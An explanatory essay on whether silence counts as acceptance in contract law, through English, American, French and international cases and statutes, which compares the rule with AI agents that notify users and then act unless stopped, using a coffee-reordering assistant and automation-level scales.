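# Silence as Acceptance in Contract Law and in AI Agents That Act Unless Stopped

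## What do the legal rule and the agent design have in common?

In contract law, silence as acceptance is the question of whether a person who receives an offer and never answers it has agreed to it. Courts in common-law countries generally say no, with some exceptions. A similar problem arises with some AI agents (programs, usually running on a language model, that take actions for a user), which announce what they are about to do and then do it unless the user objects in time. For example, an assistant that keeps an office kitchen stocked might message the office manager at 4 pm, "I will reorder 10 kg of coffee for $180 at 5 pm unless you say no." If nobody answers, it sends the order to the supplier at 5 pm.

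When an AI agent messages a manager that it will act unless she objects, and she doesn't reply, most people would want to know things such as whether she saw the message or gets one like it every month before deciding whether she agreed. Courts have asked much the same questions about unanswered letters since at least the 1860s.

### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract usually begins when one person (the offeror) makes an offer and another (the offeree) accepts it. The usual American definitions come from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a 1981 summary of judge-made law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints the main sections for students. Section 24 defines an offer as a show of willingness to make a bargain, made so that the other person can fairly understand that their assent "is invited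 and will conclude it". Section 50 defines acceptance as a "manifestation of assent" to the offer's terms, made in a way that the offer invites or requires.

The word "manifestation" matters, as a simple sale in the same course pack shows. S and B sign a document in which B agrees to buy a condominium. Later B says he thought the paper only reserved the condo for him, and the jury believes him. If a contract needs a "meeting of the minds", B wins, because he never meant to buy. If it needs only outward signs of assent, S wins (barring fraud or the like), because B signed. American courts used to talk about a meeting of the minds but now mostly decide by outward signs. CALI's *Contract Formation*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, describes this shift after centuries of asking what the parties truly intended.

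Lawyers call this the objective test, and the classic English statement of it comes from another small sale. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a buyer took some oats believing they were old, but they were new. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance* recounts that the contract could be valid despite the buyer's mistake. Blackburn J said that if a man behaves so that a reasonable man would believe he was assenting to the terms, and the other party enters into the contract "upon that belief", the first man has the same obligations as if he had meant to agree. The requirement of belief explains the rule's purpose, which is to protect someone who acted on appearances against the person who created them.

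Conduct can stand in for a signature even where the parties had planned to sign. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered a £1,682,000 project to supply production lines to a dairy company. Under a clause in the draft contract, it would not take effect until both sides had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. RTS did the work anyway, Müller paid in instalments, and in August 2005 the two agreed to change the delivery plan. The justices found a binding contract on the draft's terms, because the existence of a contract depends on what the parties communicated "by words or conduct" and not on their "subjective state of mind". They cautioned that performance is strong evidence of agreement but not proof, and that a court should not impose a contract the parties never reached.

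In one Canadian case, a thumbs-up emoji was enough to accept a contract. In March 2021, a representative of the grain buyer South West Terminal texted Saskatchewan farmer Chris Achter a photo of a signed contract with the words "Please confirm flax contract," as CTV News reported in *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case*. Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji. He did not deliver the 87 tonnes of flax that autumn, and the company sued. The trial court took the emoji as assent and awarded about C$82,000, and the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal upheld the decision by two votes to one, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*. The parties had a history of making deals informally by text, which shaped the court's view of what a reasonable bystander would take the emoji to mean, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Is an Emoji a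 Signature?* (2024). The case ended when the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear it, as The Western Producer reported in *Supreme Court gives thumbs-up emoji case the thumbs down* (2025).

If the farmer had received the same text, with the same photo and the same history behind it, but had not replied with the emoji or anything else, there would still be an offer, and a reasonable bystander could still form a view. The bystander would, however, have almost nothing to base it on.

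### Four ways to buy coffee

The office assistant's developers could have arranged the purchase in several ways. In an ask-and-wait design, the assistant asks "Shall I reorder 10 kg of coffee for $180?" and does nothing until somebody answers. If nobody does, the office runs out of coffee. The message in the example comes from a notify-then-act design. Its objection window is the hour between 4 pm and 5 pm, and its default on silence (what the system does when the window closes without an answer) is to go ahead. In an act-then-tell design, the assistant places the order at 4 pm and reports it afterwards, perhaps with a link to cancel. In a design that acts without notice, the manager finds out when the coffee arrives.

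Engineers had put these arrangements in order long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of the job to hand to the computer. They set out ten levels, running from full human control to full computer autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and Shneiderman reprinted that version in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In slightly simplified wording, with the coffee order alongside:

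| Level | What the computer does | The coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The manager notices the empty tin and does the rest |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The assistant lists every coffee on sale |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends 10 kg for $180 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Ask-and-wait |
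| 6 | Gives the human a restricted time to veto, then acts | Notify-then-act |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Act-then-tell |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Acting without notice |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Acting without notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Acting without notice |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is the biggest on the ten-level scale for a person who says nothing, because her silence stops the order at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. By level 7 her silence no longer affects the decision to act, although it may still matter afterwards if she can cancel.

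*Plan or not* (2014) compared two designs in an experiment where a person worked remotely with a search-and-rescue robot and saw only what its cameras showed. Each time the robot finished an action, the interface beeped and gave the person 10 seconds to choose the next one from a list. In one version, the robot also made a plan, highlighted its own next step, and took that step if the person didn't choose in time. In the other, it kept waiting. So whether the robot moved after 10 seconds of silence depended only on the default the researchers had set.

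A time limit alone does not show which design a system has. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which looks at data-analysis tools where the person and the software both initiate actions, describes one system that proposes merging or splitting groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. By that description, the software makes the change when the user clicks accept, so it looks a lot like ask-and-wait despite the time limit. The classification depends on what the system does if the time runs out without a response.

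Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so every gain in automation appears as a loss of human control. He would measure the two separately, and he argues that designers should often aim for a lot of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, uses this framework to sort failures into systems that automate heavily but leave people too little control and systems that do the reverse. The criticism seems right at least for notify-then-act. An assistant that gives the manager an hour during the working day and one that gives her 10 seconds at midnight are both at level 6, but she could realistically stop only the first.

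Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the coffee order, the assistant checks the stock, works out how long it will last, chooses 10 kg at $180, and places the order. The 4 pm message covers only the choice and the coming purchase. If the assistant misread the stock level, or never compared another supplier's price, the manager could read the whole message and still have no reason to object.

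### Obligation and permission

In both the contract case and the coffee case, one side has made a definite proposal and the other has not replied. Somebody then has to decide whether the silence shows agreement.

Treating silence as a yes has different consequences in the two cases. In contract law, it determines whether an obligation arises. Suppose the coffee supplier had written to the manager instead: "We will deliver 10 kg of coffee for $180 tomorrow unless you say no." This is an offer with a term about silence. If her silence were acceptance, the office would owe $180, the supplier would owe the coffee, and either could sue for breach. If it were not, the letter would create no such duty. Section 1 of the Restatement, as Davis reprints it, defines a contract as a promise or set of promises for the breach of which the law gives a remedy.

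The assistant's message proposes no bargain between the assistant and the manager. It has nothing to sell her, and the $180 goes to someone else. What her silence might supply is permission: whether placing that order was something she had allowed. And the timing of a mistake is different. A court that refuses to treat silence as acceptance is often looking at a deal that nobody has yet carried out, so the refusal can leave everyone roughly where they were. An assistant that wrongly treats silence as permission has already bought the coffee. The supplier, meanwhile, has a perfectly clear order and no idea that there was ever an unanswered message behind it. (Whether the office must pay for it is a separate question, about authority.)

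### What a silent person may be doing

By 4 pm, the manager may have read the message, thought $180 was fair, and left it alone because that gets her the coffee. In that case she has agreed, and her silence seems about as good as a typed yes.

Or she may have read the message and not cared. She drinks tea and someone else watches the kitchen budget, so either outcome would have been fine with her. Her indifference may be enough permission to order 10 kg of coffee. It would be much weaker support for buying an $18,000 espresso machine, partly because people who don't care about a message tend not to check what is in it.

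Or she was in a meeting from 3:30 to 5:30 and never saw it. Then her silence carries no information about coffee at all.

In each case, the assistant has received no reply by 5 pm, so it can't tell the cases apart. An ask-and-wait system doesn't need to, since it does nothing in any of them, but a notify-then-act system places the order every time.

The objective test spares a court from finding out what someone actually thought, but the court still needs conduct to interpret. B signed a document, Achter sent an emoji, RTS built machinery and Müller paid for it. Each of those acts shows at least that the party knew there was a proposal to respond to. A thumbs-up might mean "agreed" or only "got it", but it can hardly mean "I haven't seen this", whereas silence can. A reasonable outsider would therefore want some further fact about the manager before concluding anything, such as a read receipt,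 a reply in the same thread at 4:20 about something else, or two years of identical messages to which she had occasionally said no.

Facts like these can rule out the meeting. They are much less useful for separating agreement from indifference, because someone who approves of the order and someone who doesn't care about it both read the message and do nothing. The difference probably doesn't matter for coffee, but it does when the order turns out to be a mistake and the office wants to know who approved it.

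## Why is silence not acceptance?

Silence may not count as acceptance even when a court knows that the silent person meant to accept. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the leading English case on silence, the Court of Common Pleas accepted that a man had privately decided to take an offer he never answered, but still found no contract.

### The uncle's horse

Paul Felthouse, a London builder, wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, who was about to auction his farming stock near Tamworth. After they talked in December 1860, the uncle thought he had bought the horse for £30, and the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). On 1 January 1861 the nephew wrote to point out the mistake. The next day the uncle offered to split the difference at £30 15s and to pay the expenses from Tamworth, adding, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine" at that price.

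The nephew did not write back, but he told his auctioneer, William Bindley, that he had already sold the horse. By the nephew's account, Bindley suggested leaving it in the sale anyway and buying it in (bidding for it himself so that nobody else got it). But Bindley forgot, and on 25 February he sold the horse to a Mr Glover for £33 while the nephew's father stood by, thinking the bidding was part of the plan. Bindley wrote to the uncle the next day to apologise. The nephew wrote to the uncle on 27 February and called the horse "the one I sold to you".

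The uncle sued Bindley, not his nephew, for conversion, the wrong of dealing with someone else's property as if it were one's own. He therefore had to show that he owned the horse on the day of the auction. He won £33 at the trial in Stafford, but the trial judge let Bindley ask the full court to dismiss the claim, and it did.

Willes J, who gave the main judgment, said the uncle "had no right to impose upon the nephew a sale of his horse" by requiring him to write if he wanted to refuse. The letter of 2 January was an open offer, which the nephew could have accepted by writing back and the uncle could have withdrawn until then. Willes J thought it clear that the nephew "in his own mind" meant his uncle to have the horse at £30 15s. But the nephew had not told his uncle so, "or done anything to bind himself", so he still owned the horse when Bindley sold it. His letter of 27 February came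 too late, two days after the sale.

The Statute of Frauds was also a problem for the uncle, because it generally required a signed written note for a sale like this one unless the buyer had paid or taken delivery. Willes J held that even if the two men had made a complete spoken bargain before the auction, a note written afterwards could not count against other people who had dealt with the horse in the meantime.

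The uncle had paid nothing, so all he lost was a bargain worth about £2 5s, the gap between his price and Glover's.

### Did the nephew accept?

Later writers have questioned the decision. Koffman (2007) points out in *Formation of the contract* that the two men had already been negotiating, that the uncle had waived any need for a reply, and that the nephew meant his silence as acceptance, which fits with his instruction to Bindley. Miller argued on similar grounds in the *Modern Law Review* in 1972 that the court was wrong, though an English judge later doubted that approach.

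The problem is that the uncle did not know about the instruction. Koffman contrasts the case with *Brogden v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), in which a coal supplier sent back a draft contract with a new term in it, and the railway's manager put it in his desk. Nobody formally accepted the draft, but the House of Lords found a contract because the railway then ordered coal on the draft's terms and Brogden supplied it, so each side could see what the other was doing. John Felthouse treated the horse as sold only when he spoke to Bindley. A reasonable person in the uncle's position would have seen no conduct to interpret until after the auction, and Bindley won the case because the horse had not been sold to the uncle.

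The criticism is stronger for a dispute between the uncle and the nephew than for the uncle's claim against Bindley. Keating J, who agreed with the result, said that "there would probably have been some difficulty" if the dispute had been between uncle and nephew. On Willes J's view of the Statute of Frauds, the uncle would have lost to Bindley even if the nephew's instruction had counted as acceptance. The case is therefore rather weak support for the broad proposition that silence can never be acceptance.

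Willes J's words support a narrower rule, that an offeror cannot oblige someone to reply in order to avoid a contract. The difference matters when the person who stays silent chose that arrangement. In *Re Selectmove Ltd* (1993), a typesetting company owed tax, and its managing director proposed to pay the arrears at £1,000 a month. The tax collector said he would have to ask his superiors and would get back to him if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing from July until October, when the Revenue demanded £24,650. The company argued that the silence had completed an agreement.

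The company lost in the Court of Appeal, partly because the collector had no authority to agree on the Revenue's behalf. But Peter Gibson LJ observed that in the cases behind the general rule, the offeror had tried to impose a term about silence. He saw "no reason in principle" why silence should not be enough if the offeree himself indicates that his silence will mean yes, but he left the point undecided. In *Offeree silence and contractual agreement*, Austen-Baker (2006) takes the stricter view. He rejects the supposed exceptions, including any "duty to speak", and concludes that only conduct can accept an offer.

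### Reasons for the rule

Silence is hard to read, as it was with the office manager's coffee message, and Koffman expects much uncertainty in negotiations if courts treated it as agreement. In the German Maritime Arbitration Association's *Insurer v. Shipowner* (2000), a shipowner's agent had not reacted to a fax about contract terms, and the arbitrators refused to infer consent to the change. They went further than Koffman, writing that silence is in principle the opposite of a declaration of intent, even between merchants.

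Ambiguity cannot justify the whole rule, though. Evidence sometimes clears it up afterwards, as it did for the nephew. An offeror who writes "silence means yes" also removes some of it in advance, since a reader who wants to refuse then knows to reply. But some people never read the offer, and others read it and feel no need to answer. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, gives an example of the second group. A wine supplier, asked for renewal terms, adds that it will assume agreement if it hears nothing by the end of November. The buyer finds the terms totally unacceptable and doesn't reply. The old contract expires on 31 December, and no new one replaces it, despite what the supplier wrote.

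Replying also takes effort, and Koffman thinks offerees should not have to choose between replying and risking a contract. Otherwise a salesman could send goods to the public with a letter saying he would consider them sold unless he heard back. This reason is weak for a single letter within a family. The nephew had written to his uncle about the horse only the day before, and Koffman sees no sign that the uncle was making a nuisance of himself. The reason is much stronger when one sender writes to many people. If a trader posts 10,000 such offers and each refusal takes five minutes, refusing them all would take recipients more than 800 hours, and the trader would profit from everyone who forgot.

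Another reason is the freedom not to contract. According to UNIDROIT's commentary, the offeror took the initiative, so the offeree is free to accept, to refuse, or "simply to ignore" the offer. Bensamoun (2006) similarly connects the French rule with respect for individual liberty, and traces it to a decision of 25 May 1870 by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The court held that a person's silence, with no other circumstance, could not prove that he owed the alleged obligation.

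Of the three reasons, freedom best explains why an offeror cannot make silence count as acceptance by saying so in the offer. Even if refusing took one second and nobody could misread the silence, the uncle would still have been imposing a condition that his nephew never agreed to. But freedom does not explain the result in *Felthouse*, because the nephew had chosen to sell his uncle the horse, and the decision protected a freedom to refuse that he did not want to use.

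### Can the offeror use the rule against the offeree?

All of these reasons concern the offeree. *Silence may not be golden*, a note in a maritime law journal, also states the rule only from the offeree's side: an offeree who does nothing is not bound, even if the offer provides for acceptance by silence. Suppose Bindley had remembered his instructions and kept the horse out of the sale, but the price of horses then fell and the uncle refused to take it. Could the uncle argue that his nephew had never accepted, even though he had told his nephew that he needed no reply?

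The uncle's barrister asked the court whether his client could have refused the horse after his letter of 2 January, and clearly thought not. Willes J's reasoning suggests that he could have, since he thought the uncle could withdraw at any time before acceptance and that the nephew had not accepted. Koffman leaves the question open for readers. The same question comes up in a problem for law students, answered in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Guidance on questions in the book*. A nephew offers his uncle a vintage Morris Minor for £50,000. The uncle agrees if the nephew will deliver it, and adds that he will assume they have a deal if he hears nothing. The nephew takes the car out of an auction, the uncle changes his mind, and the market drops. The guidance invites students to imagine the uncle in *Felthouse* refusing the horse by relying on a "supposed rule" that there was no acceptance.

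One argument for holding the uncle to his word is that the requirement to communicate acceptance protects the offeror, so he should be able to waive it. English courts already allow something similar. Giret's *Contracts by conduct* reports the Court of Appeal's principle that an offeror who prescribes a signature is bound without one if he waives the requirement and goes along with another mode of acceptance. In a UNIDROIT example, a customer who will be away for two weeks tells a programmer to start at once if she wants the job, and the contract exists as soon as she starts, even if she tells nobody. In both situations, though, the offeree did something. The American Restatement goes further in section 69, under which silence is acceptance if the offeree intends to accept and the offeror has given her reason to think silence is enough.

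The argument against counting a silent person's private intention as acceptance is that it gives him a free option. An old American treatise reprinted by Chest of Books, *Waiver Of Defect In Acceptance*, holds that in a contract of mutual promises "both parties must be bound, or neither". That passage concerns an offeror who could decide afterwards whether a flawed acceptance counted, but the worry applies to a silent nephew too. He could say he had accepted if the horse turned out to be worth £25 and deny it if the horse turned out to be worth £33, because only he knows what he was thinking in January.

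The worry is real when the only evidence is what the offeree says later. It is much smaller when he did something at the time that showed his intention, as John Felthouse did by instructing Bindley before anyone knew what the horse would fetch. The uncle had also created the uncertainty and could have ended it by asking for a reply. On those facts the nephew seems to have the better case.

### Beyond English law

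Under Article 18(1) of the UN convention on international sales of goods (CISG), "silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, collected decisions applying this rule. A Danish court found no acceptance in 1998 where the parties had never dealt with each other before. A Zürich court also found none in 1996 where the addressee had stayed silent and there was no other evidence of assent.

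The words "in itself" mean that silence can sometimes count as acceptance. In a case before a Cologne court in 1994, a seller had proposed that the buyer examine the delivered goods and resell them. The buyer pursued none of its remedies, and the court treated this as accepting an offer to end the contract. In *Comment on Art. 18*, Schlechtriem (1998) takes the same position as the narrower reading of *Felthouse*, that silence can express an intention to accept if there are additional factors, but an offeror cannot supply those factors by inserting a term in his own offer.

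Article 1120 of the French Civil Code also provides that silence is not acceptance. The translation by French Business Law lists exceptions for law, custom, business relations and particular circumstances. The Cour de cassation (2005) had recognized the exception for particular circumstances before the article took its present form. In that case, the Versailles appeal court had ordered a landowner named Madar to pay for work on his land, although he had never signed or returned the second estimate, according to a translation from the University of Texas School of Law. The Cour de cassation rejected his objection, holding that silence alone was not acceptance but that circumstances could give it that meaning.

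Legislation can also give silence a meaning outside contract. An unanswered application to a French public authority used to count as refused, but a law of November 2013 made two months of silence generally count as approval. Officials who didn't reply presumably had the same intentions before and after the change.

Commercial arbitrators have applied the contract rule for decades. Trans-Lex, a database of principles used in international trade, lists awards on it going back to 1934. Its version of the rule, like the French code's, makes exceptions for established business relationships and trade usage.

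### Goods nobody ordered

Inertia selling is selling by sending people things they never asked for. The rule that silence is not acceptance only partly protects the recipient. Someone who gets an unordered box of chocolates and leaves it on a shelf has not accepted the offer. If she eats them, the seller may argue that she accepted by conduct. She may also not know the rule, and pay the bill because it looks official.

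Article 27 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) provides that a consumer's failure to respond to an unsolicited supply is not consent, and that the consumer does not have to pay for it. The rule covers goods, services, water, gas, electricity, district heating and digital content supplied in breach of the EU's ban on inertia selling. It does not apply between two businesses. Article 3(5) otherwise leaves each country's general law on forming contracts unchanged. The EU Court of Justice quoted Article 3(5) in a 2021 judgment available on BAILII.

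The U.S. Code's *Mailing of unordered merchandise* (39 U.S.C. 3009) makes it an unfair trade practice to post goods that nobody ordered, except for clearly marked free samples and goods from charities seeking contributions. The recipient may treat any unordered goods as a gift, including those samples and charity goods, and may keep, use or throw them away "without any obligation whatsoever to the sender". The statute therefore goes further than *Felthouse*, which denies the seller a contract but leaves him owning the goods and free to try selling them to someone else.

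## When do previous dealings turn silence into acceptance?

If someone has kept and paid for several similar boxes of unordered goods from the same sender, a court may decide that she has bought the next one too, because the sender had good reason to think so. In American law, section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists this among a few exceptions to the rule that silence is not acceptance.

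### The exceptions in section 69

In the text that Davis reprints, an offeree's failure to reply is an acceptance "in the following cases only", and each case requires something besides silence.

An offeree can accept an offer of services by taking their benefit, if he had a reasonable chance to reject them and reason to know that the other person expected payment. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016), a passing carpenter tells a homeowner that her porch is collapsing, that he is a professional between jobs, and that he can fix it. She says nothing, he does the work, and she owes his usual fee. The official comment to section 69, which the Idaho Court of Appeals quoted in *Vogt v. Madden* (1985), explains that the recipient's "privilege of inaction gives way" when she could prevent the other person's mistake "by a word". But Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*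 says that courts don't usually infer a promise to pay when a near relative does the work, especially one who lives in the same household.

An offeree can also accept by staying silent if the offeror invited acceptance by silence and she intends to accept. The same textbook gives the example of a friend who has left her car in your garage and writes to offer it for $4,000, adding that she will assume you accept if she hears nothing. If you keep quiet because you want the car, you have bought it. Under this rule, John Felthouse would have sold the horse to his uncle. Williston defended the idea by comparing silence to forbearance, which means refraining from something one is free to do. An offeror can ask for forbearance as acceptance, so Williston saw no reason why an offeree could not accept by refraining from replying.

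Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the American sales code, thought it "almost lewd" to give effect to an unexpressed intention in a system built on outward signs. Braucher's *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement* records the remark and explains that the drafters kept the rule anyway. Llewellyn had a point, since the friend who means yes looks no different from the friend who never opened the letter, but the rule can't bind anyone who meant no.

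The exception for previous dealings can bind an offeree to a contract he never wanted. It applies where "because of previous dealings or otherwise" it is reasonable to expect him to notify the offeror if he does not intend to accept, and his private intention is then irrelevant. The first Restatement, published in 1932, instead required that the offeree had given the offeror reason to understand his silence as assent, and that the offeror had understood it that way. Braucher says the drafters changed the wording to match the "duty to speak" that judges often mentioned. The change shifted the test from what the silence meant to what the offeree ought to have done, though the two versions usually give the same result.

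Section 69 also covers someone who treats the offeror's property as his own. Suppose a dealer leaves a lamp with a customer, priced at $80, and the customer sells it to a neighbour. The customer owes the dealer $80, whatever he intended. He would not owe $8,000 if the dealer had named that price, because the rule excludes terms that are "manifestly unreasonable". If the sale wronged the dealer, it counts as acceptance only if the dealer ratifies it (approves it afterwards), so the dealer can choose to treat it as a wrong instead. The federal mailing statute mostly exempts Americans from this rule when unordered goods come by post.

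Braucher traces these rules to two older ideas, unjust enrichment and detrimental reliance. Unjust enrichment, which stops people from keeping a benefit at someone else's expense, fits the porch example. Previous dealings fit better under detrimental reliance, the loss a person suffers by trusting appearances.

### Eel skins

The best-known case on previous dealings is *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 1893. Hobbs had sent eel skins to the whip company four or five times, and each time the company had accepted and paid for them. It kept the next batch for some months, until it could no longer return them, and never told him it was declining them. He sued for the price. The trial judge told the jury it could find for Hobbs if the company had chosen "to lie back, and to say nothing" when it had reason to suppose that he thought it was taking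 the skins.

The company objected that this would let any stranger turn a person into a buyer by sending goods. Holmes J agreed that the instruction might suggest this if it stood alone. But Hobbs "was not a stranger", and the earlier shipments had made clear that the company wanted skins more than 22 inches long and fit for its business. The jury found that these skins met both requirements, and on the company's own evidence it would have accepted such skins.

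Holmes thought the company might have had a standing offer to buy all such skins, which Hobbs would have accepted by sending them. Even without one, sending the right skins gave the company "a duty to act about them", and its silence, together with keeping the skins for an unreasonable time, could amount to acceptance.

The company's keeping the skins matters a good deal here. If Hobbs had only offered a sixth batch by letter and the company had ignored it, he would still have had the skins and could have sold them to someone else. Williston thought Massachusetts judges took the idea too far in a later case, *Wheeler v. Klaholt*. The sellers had sent goods under a supposed bargain that both sides then disowned, and they demanded either payment by return of post or the goods back at once. They heard nothing for more than a month, until the railway told them that the goods had come back. The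 court let a jury treat the delay as a purchase. Williston could find no duty to send the goods back promptly, only a duty to give them up on request.

### Orders that nobody answered

Orders taken by travelling salesmen led to a different kind of dispute. A shopkeeper would give the salesman an order on a form that made it subject to approval at head office. The order was therefore the offer, and the seller, who had asked for it, was the offeree who stayed silent.

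On 23 and 24 August 1934, a Mississippi wholesale grocer named Ammons ordered 43,916 pounds of shortening from the meat packer Wilson & Co. He heard nothing until 4 September, when he asked about shipment and learned that the company had declined the orders. The price had meanwhile risen from 7.5 to 9 cents a pound, and Ammons sued for the difference, $658.74. Wilson's salesman had worked the territory for six or eight months and had taken several earlier orders from Ammons. The company had accepted all of them and shipped within a week.

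The trial judge directed a verdict for Wilson, but in *Ammons v. Wilson & Co* (1936) the Mississippi Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that a jury should decide whether twelve days of silence, given that history, amounted to acceptance. The court did not find a contract, although people sometimes cite the case as if it had. It relied on the first Restatement, including an illustration very close to the facts, in which a seller has always shipped a customer's orders within a week. When the customer places another order and buys nothing elsewhere for a week, the seller has to fill it.

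Wilson's lawyers told the Mississippi Supreme Court that no witness had described how Ammons placed the earlier orders, so there was nothing to compare the new ones with. That seems a fair complaint, since Ammons was the only witness. The earlier orders also weaken Ammons's case somewhat, because the company had always shown its acceptance by shipping within a week. Once a week had passed with no shortening, the same history that led him to expect acceptance also gave him some reason to think that something had gone wrong. Ammons's lawyers answered that the contract was already complete by then.

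The Tennessee Supreme Court gave more weight to fairness to the buyer in *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919). On 26 March 1917 Holloway, who kept a country store, ordered goods including 50 barrels of meal, to be shipped by the end of July. On 26 May he told the company to start shipping, and it replied that it had never accepted his order. By then the price of the goods had risen about 50 percent. During those two months the company's salesman had visited Holloway as often as once a week without mentioning the order.

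The court held that the delay was unreasonable and was itself an acceptance. It did not mention any earlier dealings between the parties. Holloway offered evidence that some Memphis wholesalers always filled such orders unless they told the customer otherwise, but the court gave it no weight because it fell short of a custom. The court relied on the facts that the seller had solicited the order, the form did not allow Holloway to cancel, and some of the goods were perishable. If sellers could wait indefinitely, they could hold a customer to his order while they watched the market to see whether filling it would be profitable.

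This is the same free option that worried people about the silent nephew, but here the silent party held it in a commercial setting and prices had moved by half. Treating the offer as lapsed would also have removed the option. Under section 36 of the Restatement, which Davis also reprints, an offeree loses the power to accept after a lapse of time, so long silence normally ends an offer. That would have stopped the seller from claiming the order later, but it would also have left Holloway to buy meal at the new price after two months of thinking he had some. Whether an offer has lapsed or been accepted therefore seems to depend on whether the offeror relied on the silence and whether the other side could see that reliance.

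### The third farming season

Harold Vogt farmed 70 acres in Idaho for Bob and Neva Madden under a sharecropping agreement, which split the crop's profits between farmer and landowner. They agreed orally for 1979 and, after further talks, agreed again for 1980. The wheat made no profit in either year. When Vogt met Madden in August and September 1980 to discuss unpaid expenses, he said he planned to grow pinto beans in 1981, and by his account Madden had no objection. Under cross-examination, Vogt admitted that Madden had never said, "Yes, go ahead," and that he had just come away with the impression that they had an agreement.

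Madden remembered telling Vogt that they were "through". In late autumn he leased the land to someone else, and Vogt sued.

The jury awarded $18,540, covering the $16,540 profit that Vogt expected from the beans and $2,000 for the earlier expenses. The jury must have disbelieved Madden, so the Idaho Court of Appeals had to decide whether saying nothing would have been acceptance. The court left the $2,000 but struck out the $16,540 because Madden had taken no benefit (Vogt never farmed the land in 1981), nobody had suggested that silence would be enough, and there was no evidence that Madden meant to accept.

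Vogt's argument from previous dealings looked stronger, because he had farmed the same land for the same owner on the same terms for two years. But the court looked at how the two men had reached their earlier agreements, and found that there had been a contract "only when both parties expressly agreed". That history counted against him, because a reasonable farmer would notice if a landowner who had always given a spoken yes now gave none.

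Unlike Vogt, the eel skin seller could point to earlier shipments that had gone through with no fresh agreement that the judgment mentions. He sent the skins, and the company kept them and paid.

### What counts as a course of dealing

Lawyers call a history like this a course of dealing. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute on sales and other commercial transactions that American states have enacted. Vermont's version, in Vermont Statutes Online's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade*, defines a course of dealing as a sequence of conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that one can fairly regard as "a common basis of understanding for interpreting their expressions and other conduct". A single earlier sale is hardly a sequence, and even a long series of sales must also show how the parties understand each other.

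The code distinguishes this from a course of performance, which happens within one contract. Suppose a roaster has agreed to deliver coffee to an office every Monday but starts delivering on Tuesdays, and the office takes the deliveries for ten weeks without complaint. Since the office knew about the change and could have objected, its silence is evidence of what the contract allows and may show that it has waived the Monday term. A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or trade that people there can expect others to follow it. Holloway failed to prove that there was such a practice in Memphis.

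If a contract's express terms, course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade cannot be read consistently, they take priority in that order. This ranking does not undermine Ammons's claim, because the claim was consistent with his order forms, which made each order subject to acceptance by the seller. He agreed that Wilson had to accept, and used the earlier orders to show how Wilson did it. A buyer whose form said "no order is accepted until we confirm it in writing" would find this much harder to argue.

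### Unanswered confirmations between merchants

Merchants often make a deal by telephone and then send a written confirmation. Under the code, ignoring that confirmation has limited legal consequences, even if the parties have never dealt before.

A contract to sell goods for $500 or more is generally unenforceable against someone who has not signed a record of it. Under UCC section 2-201(2), as enacted in the Revised Code of Washington's *Formal requirements; statute of frauds*, a merchant can lose that defence by staying silent. If another merchant sends a written confirmation within a reasonable time, and the recipient has reason to know what is in it, the recipient has 10 days to object before losing the defence. According to the official comment, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, this is the only effect of failing to object. The sender still has to prove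 that the two merchants made a deal before the confirmation. If they did not, there is no contract, however long the confirmation goes unanswered.

Under Section 2-207(2), silence can change the terms of a deal. Between merchants, additional terms in a confirmation become part of the contract unless the offer ruled out additions, the recipient objects within a reasonable time, or the new terms "materially alter" the contract (Iowa Code, *Additional terms in acceptance or confirmation*). According to the comments in the D.C. Code's *Uniform Commercial Code Comment*, silence can add interest on overdue invoices or a reasonable deadline for complaints, but it normally cannot add a clause that removes the standard warranties or one that lets the seller cancel as soon as the buyer misses an invoice.

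Both rules start from an agreement the parties have already made. Silence then only removes a technical defence or adds a term that would not surprise anyone in the trade. The reasoning is that merchants read their post. For additional terms, the comments call it "fair and commercially sound" to assume that someone who did not object within a reasonable time has agreed.

German law gives the same kind of letter far more legal effect. Silence generally means neither yes nor no, but the exception is the commercial letter of confirmation. Esser's *Commercial Letters of Confirmation in International Trade* describes the law as it stood in 1988. If serious negotiations have produced an agreement, or very nearly produced one, and one party then writes to the other summarising it, a recipient who is a merchant accepts the summary unless they object immediately. German courts always regarded a week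 as too late, and in one case three days was too late.

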